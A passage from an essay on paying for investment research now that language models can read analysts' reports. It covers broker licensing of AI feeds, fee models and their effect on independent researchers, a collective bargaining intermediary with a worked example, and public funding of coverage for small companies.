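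Stronger protection would make analysis easier to charge for, but it would also limit the public's access to analysts' judgement. If the banks had won a general right to control their recommendations, a bank could have stopped newspapers from promptly reporting Meredith Whitney's downgrade of Citigroup.

### Charging for machine reading

A broker has much firmer control over its own clients, because a contract can forbid them to feed reports into a language model. Brokers and asset managers are now arguing about what it should cost to lift that ban. Gavin Skinner of Aiera, which co-sponsored Substantive Research's survey on the subject, says in A-Team Insight's *Broker Licensing Agreements Under Scrutiny as AI Reshapes Buy-Side Data and Research* that neither the licences nor the systems that control access suit machines. An ordinary licence lets named people read a report, but a model that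 answers questions for the whole firm could pass the report's contents to hundreds of colleagues who have no right to them.

No standard price for feeds has emerged. Carrodus told A-Team Insight that a feed may come at no extra charge where a broker and a manager value each other most, but other brokers and managers are still negotiating. Budgets are flat in Europe and rising slightly in North America, so any new fee has to come from another provider's income.

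Suppose a manager spends €10 million a year on research. On average, the ten largest providers receive 55.1% of a budget, or €5.51 million. If each of them adds a 10% charge for a feed and the total stays fixed, the €4.49 million left for everyone else shrinks by about 12%. Independent research firms would probably lose income. Managers' average spending on them has grown by 29% since 2022, according to figures in Mondo Visione, but is still only 9% of budgets. Licences could therefore keep the largest brokers well paid while reducing the number of separate opinions, which is a poor trade when errors are correlated.

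How a fee is calculated could matter as much as its size. A manager might pay according to how often its model draws on each broker's reports, since software can count that easily. This would favour routine updates on large companies, which people ask about every day. The pump analyst's warning about a competitor's new factory might answer only one question a year, yet be worth more than all the rest. Speakers at S&P Global's events agreed that, for human readers too, measures of volume cannot capture the value of research.

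Publishers on the open web have less to bargain with, because AI companies can often find the same facts elsewhere. Dai and colleagues argue that even with strong rights, publishers would be underpaid if each negotiated alone with a dominant AI company. They propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and divides the proceeds according to how much each creator's work adds.

In the earlier example, the AI company pays an original analyst €50 an hour for work worth €100, and she works 50 hours, half the ideal 100. If the intermediary instead charges €100 an hour, less a fixed discount of €3,000, and passes the payment on to her, she gains €100 from each extra hour. She then works the ideal 100 hours and receives €7,000. After the cost of her time she keeps €1,950, up from €1,225. The company pays €7,000 for work worth €10,000 and keeps €3,000, up from €2,500. Both gain because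 the extra hours, which the low rate had discouraged, create more value.

The scheme requires the intermediary to know how much each analyst's work is worth and which analysts do original work. Dai and colleagues assume that it does, and present the scheme as a benchmark, not as finished policy. In practice an intermediary might pay by the number of articles, which would reward websites that rewrite other people's reporting. Competition authorities might also object if rival brokers set their prices together.

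### Public and donated money

Joint payments and licences won't do much to fund research on a company that no fund manager wants to read about, and research that a company pays for won't be much use to readers who distrust the company. In both cases, taxpayers or donors could fund independent analysis, as they already do for evaluators of AI models. Free summaries would then not reduce the analysts' income.

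There is little evidence on how this would work for investment research. EU lawmakers mention the idea only in passing, encouraging national governments and ESMA to consider public or private initiatives such as marketplaces for research on smaller companies. The cost need not be large. If basic coverage of a small company cost £50,000 a year, covering all 297 AIM companies in Fu and colleagues' sample that had no analysts would cost about £15 million a year, or 1% of what the FCA estimated British managers were spending on research through commissions in 2014.

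Independence would be harder to arrange. A finance ministry that wants companies to list in London may be reluctant to pay for a report that calls one of them overvalued, and a donor may own shares in the companies covered. A small levy on trading would spread the cost over many payers, none of whom could threaten to withdraw over one report. But someone would still have to choose which analysts to hire and keep. After 2018, fund managers made that choice, and individual forecasts got slightly better. A public body would need some other way to notice when an analyst had stopped doing original research, such as visiting factories.
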